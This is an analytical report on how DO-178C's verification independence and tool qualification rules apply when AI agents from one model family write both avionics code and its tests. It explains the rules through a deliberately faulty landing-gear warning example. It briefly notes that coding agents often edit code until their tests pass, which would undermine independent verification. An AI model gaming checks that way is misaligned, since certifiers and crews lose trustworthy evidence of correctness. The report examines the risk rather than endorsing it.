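# Verification Independence under DO-178C When One AI Model Family Writes Both Code and Tests

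## What is DO-178C, and how do code and tests relate in it?

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the document aviation authorities use to judge the software in civil aircraft. The US standards body RTCA publishes it, as does its European counterpart, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), under the number ED-12C. Holloway and Graydon (2018) note in *Explicate ’78*, their study of the document for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the two versions have the same content apart from the numbering.

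The first edition of DO-178 dates from 1982. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, introduced the present five software levels in 1992, and DO-178C followed in December 2011. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, the committee wanted to update the text "without raising the bar" and to keep its objectives independent of any particular technology. Three separate supplements cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool without checking its output. All of these documents date from 2011, and none is about AI-written code.

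DO-178C is a recognized way to comply with the airworthiness rules for software, but it is not law. In the United States, its standing comes from *AC 20-115D* (2017), an FAA advisory circular (AC) that presents it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. An applicant, the company seeking approval, may propose another means, but one that chooses the circular's must follow it in every respect that applies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching text, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), where AMC stands for acceptable means of compliance. EASA requires any alternative to give an equivalent level of software safety and must approve it for the particular product. Aviation Today (2017) reported that the European text came out of two years of work with the FAA and industry associations.

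The FAA (2026) listed AC 20-115E, a future revision of its circular, in a June 2026 status report to RTCA. Six months earlier, the FAA (2025) had called it only a potential revision. The stated reason for the revision is DO-395, an unfinished supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. A separate standard for drones and some light aircraft, ED-356, is also in draft, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) invited comments on it until 24 August.

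The core of DO-178C is a list of objectives, which are results the applicant has to show. It also describes activities that would achieve each objective and evidence that would demonstrate it. Ten tables in Annex A sort the objectives by process, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) gives their titles. Table A-5 covers verification of the source code, Table A-6 covers testing of the finished program, and Table A-7 covers verification of the verification results. Table A-7 is important for AI-written tests because an applicant whose tests all pass still has to show that the test procedures are correct.

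An applicant must meet DO-178C's objectives but can negotiate the activities used to meet them. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* quotes the passage that lets an applicant adopt "alternative activities" if the authority approves. An applicant could therefore propose an unusual way of writing tests. It is harder to establish that the result satisfies the objective and, for some objectives, that it does so with independence, meaning that someone other than the item's developer carried out the verification.

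### Software levels

The number of objectives depends on the software level. Engineers set the level by assessing the worst effect a function's failure could have on the aircraft. The counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a summary by a vendor of test tools. The examples are typical, but the safety assessment for a particular aircraft can put similar equipment at a different level.

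| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Typical example | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | Fly-by-wire flight control | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, serious injuries | Collision-avoidance computer that instructs pilots to climb or descend | 69 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major: a significant loss of margin or much more work for the crew | Terrain warning computer | 62 | Statement coverage |
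| D | Minor: a slight loss of margin | Cockpit voice recorder | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | Seat-back entertainment | 0 | None |

The number of objectives rises unevenly between levels. Going from D to C adds 36, and much of the increase comes from the detailed design. At level D, in the argument that Holloway and Graydon reconstruct, the applicant shows that the program satisfies its high-level requirements. From level C upwards, the program must also satisfy its low-level requirements. If one agent writes code from low-level requirements and another writes tests from them, both are therefore working on material for which DO-178C requires close scrutiny only at levels A, B and C.

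Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. It adds the strictest form of structural coverage and a check that the machine code corresponds to the source code, since a compiler can insert instructions that no programmer wrote. The larger change from B to A is in how many objectives require independence.

### From requirement to program

Software under DO-178C starts from system requirements, which describe what the equipment as a whole must do. Engineers allocate some of these to software and refine them in steps. Wong (2014), in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, interviewed Romanski, the head of a verification company who sat on the DO-178C committee. Romanski describes high-level requirements as the software's intended behaviour at its boundary with the system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code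 directly from them.

An invented example, a landing-gear warning, shows the chain:

1. **System requirement.** The aircraft shall warn the crew if it is about to land without its gear down.
2. **High-level requirement.** The software shall sound the gear warning whenever the aircraft is on approach below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down.
3. **Low-level requirement.** Set `gear_warning` to true if `low_approach` is true and the gear is not locked down, using the inputs `nose_locked`, `left_locked` and `right_locked`. Otherwise set it to false.
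4. **Source code.** A few lines that compute `gear_warning` from the four inputs.
5. **Executable object code.** The machine instructions that a compiler and linker produce from the source, and that fly on the aircraft.

The applicant must be able to trace each system requirement that falls to software down to code, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. Romanski's company finds that one high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, and that one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. Where a link is not obvious, its engineers attach a written explanation for auditors to read.

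The whole chain depends on the system requirements, which DO-178C takes as given, leaving safety analysis to other documents. Holloway spells out the implied reasoning that if the requirements include everything safety needs, then software that meets them is safe enough, and verification can concentrate on correctness. In 2012 Holloway noted that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, are a reminder of how important the condition about requirements is. The flight-control function at issue relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor because its designers had specified it that way.

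### Why tests come from requirements

A test runs the program on a set of inputs and compares the output with an expected result. Testing in DO-178C is meant to demonstrate that the software satisfies its requirements and that errors with unacceptable consequences have been removed. For both purposes, the expected result has to come from the requirements.

Suppose that the programmer in the gear example misunderstands the phrase "the gear is not locked down". An aircraft has three sets of wheels, and the warning should sound if any of them is unlocked. The programmer takes the phrase to mean that all three are unlocked, and writes:

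```
gear_warning = false;
if (low_approach && !nose_locked && !left_locked && !right_locked)
    gear_warning = true;
```

This program gives no warning when the nose wheel is locked and both main wheels are still up. A tester who works from the requirement and understands it expects a warning, so the test fails, as it should. If the tester works from the code instead, they record "no warning" as the expected result, and the test passes because it compares the program with itself.

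Some products analyse code and generate tests from its structure. Romanski calls this a violation of DO-178C and thinks the engineers who review projects on the FAA's behalf should fail it. He also sees why it tempts people, since low-level requirements can be so close to the code that the difference looks academic. They are that close in the gear example, where the difference results in a landing on the nose wheel without a warning.

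An AI agent that writes tests does not fit neatly into the class of product that Romanski had in mind in 2014. It can derive expected results from a requirement written in English. If it can also read the source code, it can derive them from the code instead, and the finished test file may look much the same either way.

### What structural coverage measures

In structural coverage analysis, the applicant runs the requirements-based tests, records which parts of the code they exercised, and investigates any parts they missed. Holloway stresses that this analysis is not a kind of testing, and he harshly criticizes people who speak of "MC/DC testing".

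A coverage gap can occur because the tests or requirements are incomplete, or because a programmer or the compiler added code that no requirement mentions. Such code worries certifiers because it could do something unintended in flight, and requirements-based tests aren't written to exercise it. Romanski points out that coverage also provides an agreed point at which to stop testing, which could otherwise go on forever.

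The required measure gets stricter with the level, and the four conditions in the gear code show how:

- **Statement coverage**, for level C, means that the tests execute every statement at least once. One test is enough here, with the aircraft low and all three wheels unlocked.
- **Decision coverage**, for level B, means that every decision comes out both true and false, and that the tests use every entry and exit point. That takes two tests.
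- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)**, for level A, adds that each condition must be shown to affect the outcome independently. Starting from the test in which the warning sounds, the tester flips one condition at a time and sees the warning stop. That makes five tests.

Trying every combination of the four conditions would take sixteen tests, and the number doubles with each further condition. Holloway traces MC/DC to a compromise over this problem. The committee for DO-178B wanted level A logic fully explored, accepted that full truth tables were impractical, and adopted a method from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had already tried on software. The official rationale gives little justification for the lower levels beyond stating that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory" for level C. The thresholds rest on engineering judgement and experience, and the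 rationale gives no measured relation between coverage and the number of faults left in the code.

Now let the tester make the same mistake as the programmer. The tester works from the requirement, as DO-178C demands, but also believes that the warning should sound only when all three wheels are unlocked. These are the five tests for MC/DC:

| Test | On low approach? | Wheels locked | Tester expects | Program gives | Correct result |
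|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | No | None | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| 3 | Yes | Nose only | Silence | Silence | **Warning** |
| 4 | Yes | Left only | Silence | Silence | **Warning** |
| 5 | Yes | Right only | Silence | Silence | **Warning** |

All five tests pass, and coverage is complete by the Level A standard. Three of the tests put the program in the dangerous situation and list silence as the correct result. More coverage would not help, because coverage depends only on the inputs the tests supply and the code they reach, not on the expected results.

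The example is deliberately simple. DO-178C also provides for reviews of the low-level requirements, and a competent reviewer should object to wording as loose as "the gear is not locked down". A review of the code or test procedures might also catch the error. But each of these reviews depends on the reviewer reading the requirement differently from the person who got it wrong.

### Two agents from one model family

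In this report, an AI model is a trained neural network that writes text or code. Avionics engineers also use "model" to mean a design model, which is a diagram or specification from which they generate code. An agent is an AI model that runs with tools and instructions to carry out a task over many steps, such as opening files, writing a function, compiling it and correcting the errors. A model family is a group of AI models from one developer that share much of their training data, methods or ancestry. Successive versions of Anthropic's Claude belong to one family, and OpenAI's GPT models to another.

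Suppliers already offer such tools for safety-critical work. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with formal proof. The guide *DO-178C* documents a software toolkit whose commands generate acceptance, system, integration and unit tests for an example flight management project, including unit tests aimed at MC/DC for level A. Both descriptions come from the products' makers, so they show that the tools exist, but not that an authority has accepted the output.

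The rest of this report concerns an arrangement with two AI agents. The first writes the source code from the low-level requirements. The second uses the same model, or another from the same family, and writes the test cases, procedures and expected results from the same requirements in a separate session. A conventional tool then runs the tests and measures structural coverage.

"Separate session" means that the second agent starts without the first one's conversation, notes or intermediate reasoning. The applicant decides whether the second agent can open the source code, and a careful applicant would block access. These measures stop one agent from copying the other's interpretation of a requirement, but both agents still receive the same wording and have some training in common, either of which could lead them to misread "not locked down" in the same way.

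## What does DO-178C mean by independence, and where does it require it?

Under DO-178C, verification is independent when it is done by a person other than the item's developer, or by a tool that does the equivalent. A filled circle beside an objective in Annex A means that the applicant should satisfy it with independence. This requirement applies to fewer than half of the objectives even at level A, and at levels C and D it applies to none of the objectives for verifying code or tests.

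### The definition, clause by clause

The glossary defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. It then sets one condition for verification and another for quality assurance. Section 6.2.e repeats the condition for verification and adds a rule about tests. A bilingual reprint on the Chinese developers' site CSDN, *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, gives the English wording, which comes to three sentences:

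1. Verification is independent when someone other than the developer of the item carries it out.
2. A tool may achieve "equivalence to the human verification activity".
3. Whoever wrote a set of low-level test cases "should not be the same person who developed the associated Source Code".

"Separation of responsibilities" refers to tasks, not to employers or departments. "Objective evaluation" means evaluation free of bias, which is difficult for a programmer checking their own function because they can miss errors when they remember what they meant to write.

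Under the phrase "developer of the item", independence depends on who developed a particular piece of work, not on job titles. An engineer who writes flap code can still independently review a colleague's landing-gear code. Under section 6, verification detects and reports errors, while removing them is a development activity. A tester who repairs the landing-gear code to make a failing test pass has therefore developed part of that code and, on a plain reading, can no longer verify that part independently. Coding agents often run tests and edit the code until they pass, so an applicant would have to confine the testing agent to reporting errors.

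The sentence about tools raises the question of whether an AI agent stands in for the person or counts as a tool. That question needs to be treated separately.

Without the rule about low-level tests, a programmer could write the tests for their own code and ask a colleague to run them, and the applicant could argue that someone other than the developer had done the verification. But running a test takes little judgement. Most of the judgement goes into writing the test case, because the expected result reflects how its author understood the requirement.

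The FAA's comparison of DO-178B and DO-178C lists this clarification of independence among the changes and tells the agency's engineers to make sure applicants are using it, especially for low-level tests. Its wording is firmer than RTCA's, saying that the test cases "cannot" come from the person who coded the requirements. The comparison's disclaimer states that it is a guide and not policy, but it shows how FAA specialists read the word "should". EASA uses the same verb when it writes that the applicant "should satisfy all of the objectives" for the software level. For an applicant who has chosen DO-178C as the means of compliance, "should" does not make the point optional.

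### Which objectives carry independence

The list below contains every verification objective in tables A-3 to A-7 that requires independence at level A or level B. Its level B column matches the thirteen objectives that Holloway and Graydon set out in their reconstruction of the argument behind DO-178C.

Partitioning keeps a fault in one part of the software from disturbing another. A parameter data item is a set of values that configures the software without changing its code. Components can depend on one another through shared data (data coupling) and through calls (control coupling). Software is robust if it responds correctly to abnormal inputs.

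| Annex A reference | Objective | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-3.1 | High-level requirements comply with system requirements | Yes | Yes |
| A-3.2 | High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Yes | Yes |
| A-3.7 | Algorithms in the high-level requirements are accurate | Yes | Yes |
| A-4.1 | Low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements | Yes | Yes |
| A-4.2 | Low-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Yes | Yes |
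| A-4.7 | Algorithms in the design are accurate | Yes | Yes |
| A-4.8 | Architecture is compatible with high-level requirements | Yes | No |
| A-4.9 | Architecture is consistent | Yes | No |
| A-4.13 | Partitioning is sound | Yes | No |
| A-5.1 | Source code complies with low-level requirements | Yes | Yes |
| A-5.2 | Source code complies with the architecture | Yes | No |
| A-5.6 | Source code is accurate and consistent | Yes | No |
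| A-5.8 | Parameter data file is correct and complete | Yes | Yes |
| A-5.9 | Verification of the parameter data file is achieved | Yes | Yes |
| A-6.3 | Program complies with low-level requirements | Yes | Yes |
| A-6.4 | Program is robust with low-level requirements | Yes | No |
| A-7.1 | Test procedures are correct | Yes | No |
| A-7.2 | Test results are correct and discrepancies explained | Yes | No |
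| A-7.3 | Tests cover the high-level requirements | Yes | No |
| A-7.4 | Tests cover the low-level requirements | Yes | No |
| A-7.5 | MC/DC is achieved | Yes | Not an objective |
| A-7.6 | Decision coverage is achieved | Yes | Yes |
| A-7.7 | Statement coverage is achieved | Yes | Yes |
| A-7.8 | Coverage of data and control coupling is achieved | Yes | Yes |
| A-7.9 | Machine code that does not trace to source code is verified | Yes | Not an objective |

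Quality assurance, in table A-9, adds five objectives with independence at levels A, B and C, and two at level D.

| Level | Verification objectives with independence | Quality assurance objectives with independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rapita Systems gives totals of 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, three more at each level than the totals given here. It may have counted the three objectives for liaison with the certification authority, which Annex A lists at every level but does not mark as requiring independence.

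Level A has twelve more objectives with independence than level B. Two of the twelve, MC/DC and the check on untraceable machine code, exist only at level A. The other ten also apply at level B, where the developer may do the checking. Holloway and Graydon conclude that every difference between the two levels is a matter of confidence. In their reconstruction, independence is part of the argument about how much to trust the evidence, which is separate from the argument that the software is correct. Two projects could therefore have identical code and test results, but the authority would have less reason to trust the results of the one without independent verification.

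DO-178C mostly requires independence where a checker has to decide what a requirement means or whether something complies with it. It doesn't require independence at any level for traceability or conformance to coding standards. This pattern looks deliberate, but DO-178C gives almost no reasons. Holloway and Graydon recall that during the committee's attempts to write a full rationale, members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. Members disagreed even more about which objectives belong at which level. Arguments that depend on why the committee required independence for a particular objective are therefore weak.

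### The marks that matter for code and tests

When one agent writes code from low-level requirements and another writes the tests, the relevant marks are in the last three tables.

Levels A and B both require someone other than the programmer to confirm that the code complies with the low-level requirements. At Level A, someone other than the programmer must also confirm that the code complies with the software architecture and is accurate and consistent, which covers arithmetic overflow, uninitialized variables and worst-case timing.

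For low-level testing, the independence mark at level B covers compliance but not robustness. Going by the marks alone, a level B programmer could write the tests for how their own landing gear code handles a sensor that reports "locked" and "unlocked" at once. At level A, someone else has to write those tests too.

Tests from high-level requirements carry no independence at all, even at level A. The programmer may write them.

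Table A-7 covers verification of the testing itself, so the developer of the item being verified is the tester. At level A, someone other than the tester must confirm that the test procedures and results are correct and that the tests cover the requirements. At level B, the tester may confirm all of this alone. Level B still requires independence for the table's objectives on statement coverage, decision coverage and coupling, but none of these would reveal a wrong expected result.

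The rule that the tester and the programmer must be different people matters more at level B than at level A, because at level B nobody else has to review the expected results independently. If the tester shares the programmer's mistake, the independent review of the source code is the main remaining chance to catch it.

Taken literally, the independence marks on code and tests require only two people, even at level A. The tester can review the source code and the programmer can review the test procedures, because neither developed what they are reviewing. The definition does not require a fresh perspective, which two people who have spent months on the same forty requirements would probably lack.

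### Discussion paper 19

RTCA's fullest treatment of independence is discussion paper 19 in DO-248C, a companion volume to DO-178C. It includes a table that interprets independence for each verification objective. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from the test-tool vendor LDRA, summarizes the discussion paper. According to the FAA's comparison, all of DO-248C is supporting information, so it explains DO-178C without adding requirements for applicants.

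According to LDRA, independence is meant to prevent a single misinterpretation from affecting both design and verification. In the gear example, if the programmer misreads the requirement but the tester reads it correctly, a failed test exposes the mistake. The rule in section 6.2.e that low-level tests and source code should have separate authors serves this purpose directly.

The discussion paper also explains the looser treatment of high-level tests. Developing high-level requirements is generally more collaborative, so the person who designed or coded the software may write the tests for them. The thinking seems to be that when several engineers have debated a requirement, a programmer who was present isn't relying only on their own interpretation of it. A low-level requirement, by contrast, may have had only one author and one reader.

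LDRA's reason for the rule makes sense for people, but it depends on the programmer having taken part in the discussion that produced the requirement. An agent that receives a finished high-level requirement has only the text. An applicant who let one agent write both the code and the high-level tests would comply with the rule, but LDRA's reason for it would not apply.

Parameter data gets the strictest treatment. Someone other than the data file's author must verify it, and another independent reviewer must confirm that the verification was done properly. A wrong value in a configuration file can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, and it may be much harder to spot, since a number such as 500 looks plausible even when it is wrong.

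The discussion paper leaves out the objective on untraceable machine code. A compiler or similar tool typically generates that code, so whoever verifies it is not its author. By the same reasoning, a human who checks AI-written code is not its developer, but this doesn't establish whether a checker that is also a machine would be independent.

DO-178C's definition of independence does not require the verifier to belong to a different company or report to a different manager. LDRA's commercial and practical advice is to use a dedicated verification team anyway, either in-house or under contract. LDRA also warns that an applicant who hires one still has to oversee its work.

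Standards in some other industries do consider a person's place in the organization. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires an independent person, department or organization to assess functional safety, depending on how serious the consequences of a failure could be. EN 50716, the railway software standard that replaced EN 50128 in 2023, divides the work among roles such as implementer, tester, verifier and validator, and restricts which of these one person may combine. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, grades the independence of its safety reviews, audits and assessments from I0 to I3, ranging from a different person, through a different team, to someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. DO-178C requires less organizational separation than the upper grades of these scales, but it applies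 independence to items as small as the authorship of a set of low-level tests. All of these standards measure independence by the position of a person or team, and an AI agent has no obvious position in an organization.

### CAST-26 and the 2024 topic paper

Rapita says that DO-178C does not further define independence, and refers readers to CAST-26, *Verification Independence*, for clarification. CAST-26 dates from 2006 and interprets the older edition, DO-178B. Rapita's advice was better under that edition, before RTCA added the rule on test authors to section 6.2.e.

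CAST-26 also has weak regulatory standing. FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page describes the team as an international group of regulators that first met in November 1990 to give consistent comments on the draft of DO-178B. Its position papers were neither policy nor guidance. The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the links to its papers. An applicant could not base a compliance case on CAST-26, though an engineer may still find it useful as a record of how regulators once thought about the question.

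The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group that RTCA and EUROCAE run jointly, gives a more recent interpretation in its topic paper FTP1041 (2024). The paper answers a question from industry about what independence means for one tool qualification objective. That objective is to verify that a tool, once installed where engineers will use it, does what its operational requirements specify.

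The forum reasons that the tool is the target of the verification, so for tools at the two highest qualification levels, TQL-1 and TQL-2, the people who create the verification and validation cases should not be the people who developed the tool. This extends the rule on low-level tests from airborne code to tools, since in both cases someone other than the item's author should write the cases that test it. It shows that industry experts still treated authorship of test cases as central to independence in June 2024. They also still referred to "persons" and did not mention AI.

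The forum cannot amend DO-330, and it labels its papers as informational only. Under its answer, though, anyone qualifying an AI-based tool at those levels would need someone outside the group that built the tool to write its test cases. For an AI agent, somebody would first have to decide who "developed the tool": the company that trained the model, the supplier that gave it instructions and access to files, or both.

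### Quality assurance has a different kind of independence

For quality assurance, the glossary also requires that the people who do it have the authority to ensure corrective action. A tester only needs to report a fault, since fixing it is the developers' job. But a quality auditor who finds that a team skipped its planned reviews must be able to make the team do them, even if that delays delivery.

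Quality assurance staff check whether the project followed its approved plans, and before delivery they conduct a conformity review of the finished software and its records. These are the only two quality assurance objectives that apply at level D. From level C up, staff also check that the project followed its standards, that it met its own criteria for moving from one stage to the next, and that the plans and standards comply with DO-178C and agree with each other. DO-178B was vague about this last check. The FAA's comparison advises the agency's engineers to look for evidence of it, such as a matrix that maps the plans to the objectives, and to check a sample of the plans themselves if the records show only that a review took place.

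For a project with two AI agents, an auditor could confirm that the testing agent ran in a separate session without access to the source code, provided that the plans required this and the logs recorded it. But the auditor could not tell from this whether the two agents understood the gear requirement differently.

### Different people and different understanding

DO-178C's independence rule is worded in terms of different people. Its purpose, according to discussion paper 19, is for one person to catch the other's misreading. DO-178C uses separate people as a stand-in for that purpose because an authority can check who did the work but can't inspect two engineers' understanding of a sentence in the same way. The applicant must describe its methods for achieving independence in the Software Verification Plan, and LDRA advises keeping evidence that whoever performed a review or test had no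 part in the development.

Even among humans, having different people write the code and the tests doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Suppose the programmer and the tester on the gear warning both learned the trade from the same senior engineer, who always used "the gear" to mean all the wheels together. The applicant has met the rule on test authors because they are different people, yet the tests still pass and the warning still stays silent. At level A, a reviewer must also approve the test procedures, but this adds no protection if the reviewer learned the same meaning from the same engineer.

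A second person can also find problems in the requirements, in addition to producing a second set of expected results. According to Section 6.2 of the CSDN reprint, developing test cases may provide a further check on whether the requirements are consistent and complete. For example, a tester who has to write down an expected result for "nose wheel locked, main wheels up" may ask the requirement's author whether the warning should sound for any unlocked wheel or only when all of them are unlocked. The author then fixes the ambiguous sentence before anybody runs a test. Much of the benefit of a second person may come from such questions, which don't appear in the test results. An agent that settles on an interpretation without asking would not provide this benefit, however good its tests look.

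The glossary's phrase "objective evaluation" mainly addresses bias, people's tendency to judge their own work kindly. Discussion paper 19 mainly addresses shared misreading, which can happen even between two people who have no loyalty to each other's work. LDRA doesn't separate the two, listing familiarity and confirmation bias alongside the danger of a misinterpretation that spreads. Combining them does little harm for human engineers, because bringing in a second person helps with both. The distinction matters for AI agents because a separate session removes one source of bias, the tendency to defend earlier choices, but leaves the risk of a shared misreading.

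Verification can already pass incorrect code in aviation software built with model-based development. Engineers generate the code from a design model and may do much of the verification against that same model. LDRA warns that the generated code can match the design model but not the real world, for instance because a sign is reversed. It recommends additional verification against the requirements. Even if the code generator and the verification tool are entirely separate products, both rely on the same design model to define correct behaviour.

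An applicant who relies on two agents of one family could argue that the definition concerns only who did the work, and that discussion paper 19 is only supporting information. The argument has some force, because the purpose given in the discussion paper is not itself an objective. But the glossary weakens it by requiring a separation of responsibilities that *ensures* objective evaluation. The argument also assumes that two sessions of an AI model count as two persons under section 6.2.e, a question the committee had no reason to consider in 2011.

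## Does an AI agent count as a person or a tool under the rules?

An AI agent fits DO-178C's idea of a tool much better than it fits the word "person". O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* defines a software tool as "a computer program or a functional part thereof" that helps engineers develop, transform, test or analyse software, and an agent that writes code or tests broadly fits that definition. But calling the agent a tool doesn't settle whether its tests are independent. If engineers check everything it produces, they are doing the verification themselves, whereas the applicant has to qualify the tool if they rely on its output unchecked.

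### Three ways to classify the two agents

An applicant who wanted to use as few engineers as possible would argue that each session counts as an author. If one session wrote the code and another wrote the tests, the tests would come from a different "person" even if the same engineer started both sessions, and a second engineer would add no independence.

The definition of independence counts against treating an AI session as a person. It compares tools with human verification, which implies that the person is human. It also requires a separation of responsibilities, and a session cannot hold a responsibility. An authority can ask an engineer why they expected silence from the gear warning in a particular test, and the engineer's employer can retrain them if the answer is poor, whereas a finished session leaves only a log. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance lists "avoid personification"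 among its guiding principles, which suggests the agency would be reluctant to treat a session as a person.

If the argument held, the independence marks in Annex A would also constrain hardly anyone. New sessions cost almost nothing, so the applicant could open a third to review the test procedures and a fourth to review the code, and meet all 25 verification objectives that require independence at level A with one engineer.

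A better version of the argument appeals to the rule's purpose, since a fresh session does supply a second reading of the requirement. Only empirical evidence can show whether the second reading would differ from the first when the first is wrong, however "person" is defined.

It is more natural to treat both agents as unqualified tools, like very capable editors, and the engineers who direct them as the authors. The engineer who instructs the coding agent and accepts its code is the developer, and the engineer who does the same for the testing agent and its tests is the verifier. An engineer who does both has written the tests for their own code, which breaks the rule on test authors at levels A and B. One engineer may direct both agents at levels C and D, where no objective for verifying code or tests requires independence. With two engineers, the applicant meets the letter of the rule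 at every level.

An agent, unlike a compiler, often needs someone to explain what a requirement means. This weakens the argument, similar to discussion paper 19's reasoning about compiler-generated code, that a lone engineer is independent of both agents because the agents are the authors and the engineer only reviews. Suppose the engineer adds the note "Treat the gear as locked down if any wheel is locked" to both agents' instructions. Both agents would follow it, and the tests would confirm the faulty warning, even if each agent would have read the requirement correctly without the note. A second engineer might have written a different note or asked someone what the requirement meant.

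Having two engineers helps only if they do the work that makes them authors. Suppose the testing agent produces 400 test cases overnight and the second engineer approves them all the next morning. The project's records would list a verifier who was not the developer, just as they would if the engineer had worked out every expected result by hand, but the applicant would have relied on the agent's output without verifying it.

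The remaining option is to admit that reliance and present the testing agent as a tool that replaces a human verifier. The definition of independence allows a tool to fill that role, so one engineer could in principle direct both agents, and a second would be useful mainly for the qualification work. However, qualification alone would not be enough. According to *DO-330/ED-215*, Pothon's (2013) guide to the tool qualification document, one tool may verify another's output only if a single error cannot affect both, and the separation must be greater when the objective requires independence.

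| Status of the agents | One engineer directs both | Two engineers direct one each | What the applicant has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session is a person | Meets the rule on test authors | Meets it, with no added benefit | That "person" includes a session |
| Unqualified tools, with engineers as the authors | Fails at levels A and B, allowed at C and D | Meets it | That the engineers verified all the output |
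| The testing agent replaces a human verifier | Could meet it | Could meet it | That the agent is qualified, and that one error cannot affect both agents |

Of the three options, treating the engineers as the authors requires the least from a certification authority, because it applies the rules as engineers already do for other software, but it also saves the least labour.

### When a tool needs qualification

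Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, an applicant must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output as section 6 describes. If engineers do verify the output, the tool needs no qualification, even if it is unreliable.

"Verify" has a strict meaning here. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) explains that the applicant may combine reviews, analyses and other tools, but that together they must satisfy every objective that applies to the output. For source code, this means all of table A-5, including compliance with the low-level requirements and the architecture, so reading through the code and finding it sensible would not be enough.

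Where the applicant does rely on unverified output, section 12.2 sorts tools by the harm an error in them could do:

- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, when the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development process.
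- **Criterion 3** covers a tool that could miss an error but whose output the applicant doesn't use in that further way.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Rapita Systems publishes the values for the first two criteria, and Pothon gives TQL-5 for the third.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
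| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The coding agent falls under criterion 1 if nobody verifies its code. Among conventional tools, the usual example of criterion 1 is the automatic code generator used in model-based development. Taft, Richa and Toom reported in *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator* (2016) that engineers often put the effort for TQL-1 at hundreds of hours per thousand lines of the tool's own code. Verifying a 100,000-line generator by traditional methods might cost about five million dollars. They knew of one commercial generator that had reached TQL-1.

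An applicant would therefore almost certainly leave the coding agent unqualified and verify its code. This choice reduces the certification credit the applicant can claim, meaning the authority's acceptance that an objective is satisfied. The maker of a qualified code generator can show once, during qualification, that the generator translates correctly, and the applicant may then claim credit for some of the low-level testing. Pothon writes that an unqualified generator gives the applicant no relief from testing. AI-written code would need the full set of requirements-based tests, which makes a testing agent attractive.

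### Which criterion the testing agent meets

The answer depends on the certification credit the applicant claims for the agent's work. If engineers check every test case and procedure against its requirement, none of DO-178C's tool qualification criteria applies and the agent is a drafting aid.

An engineer could instead write the test cases, with their inputs and expected results, and have the agent turn them into executable test procedures that nobody reviews. Pothon uses this kind of tool to illustrate criterion 3, with the credit limited to the objective that test procedures are correct (A-7.1). TQL-5 is enough, even at level A. This is fairly safe because the agent only has to put a person's decisions into code. In the gear warning example, a person has already decided that "nose wheel locked, main wheels up" should produce a warning.

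Here the agent also decides what correct behaviour is, because it writes the expected results and the applicant wants to skip reviewing them. By analogy with Pothon's example, this still looks like criterion 3, since the credit covers only whether the test procedures are correct and whether they cover the requirements. On that reading, TQL-5 would suffice for the agent even when the software is level A and no human checks its decisions.

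An authority could well object that writing tests and reviewing them are separate processes, so an applicant who automates the writing and drops the review has eliminated a second process, and criterion 2 applies. The wording seems to allow either answer. The criteria date from 2011, when a tool that "could fail to detect an error" was typically a code checker or a coverage analyser, and nobody needed to consider tools that interpret English sentences.

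Criterion 2 clearly applies if the applicant argues that the agent's tests are so thorough that nobody needs to review the source code. DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, as Pothon explains, and skipping the review removes one of them. The tool therefore needs qualification at TQL-4 for software levels A and B. If the applicant cannot assemble the evidence for TQL-4, it may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the tests.

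An agent that edits the source code to make a failing test pass falls under criterion 1 unless someone verifies the edits. Taft and colleagues note that a separate checking tool can stay at TQL-4 because it cannot insert errors. An agent with write access to the code repository can insert errors, so it cannot stay at TQL-4 on that basis.

| Use of the testing agent | Criterion | Levels A and B | Levels C and D |
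|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers verify all its tests | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| It turns approved test cases into procedures that nobody reviews | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It writes test cases and expected results that nobody reviews | 3, arguably 2 | TQL-5, arguably TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
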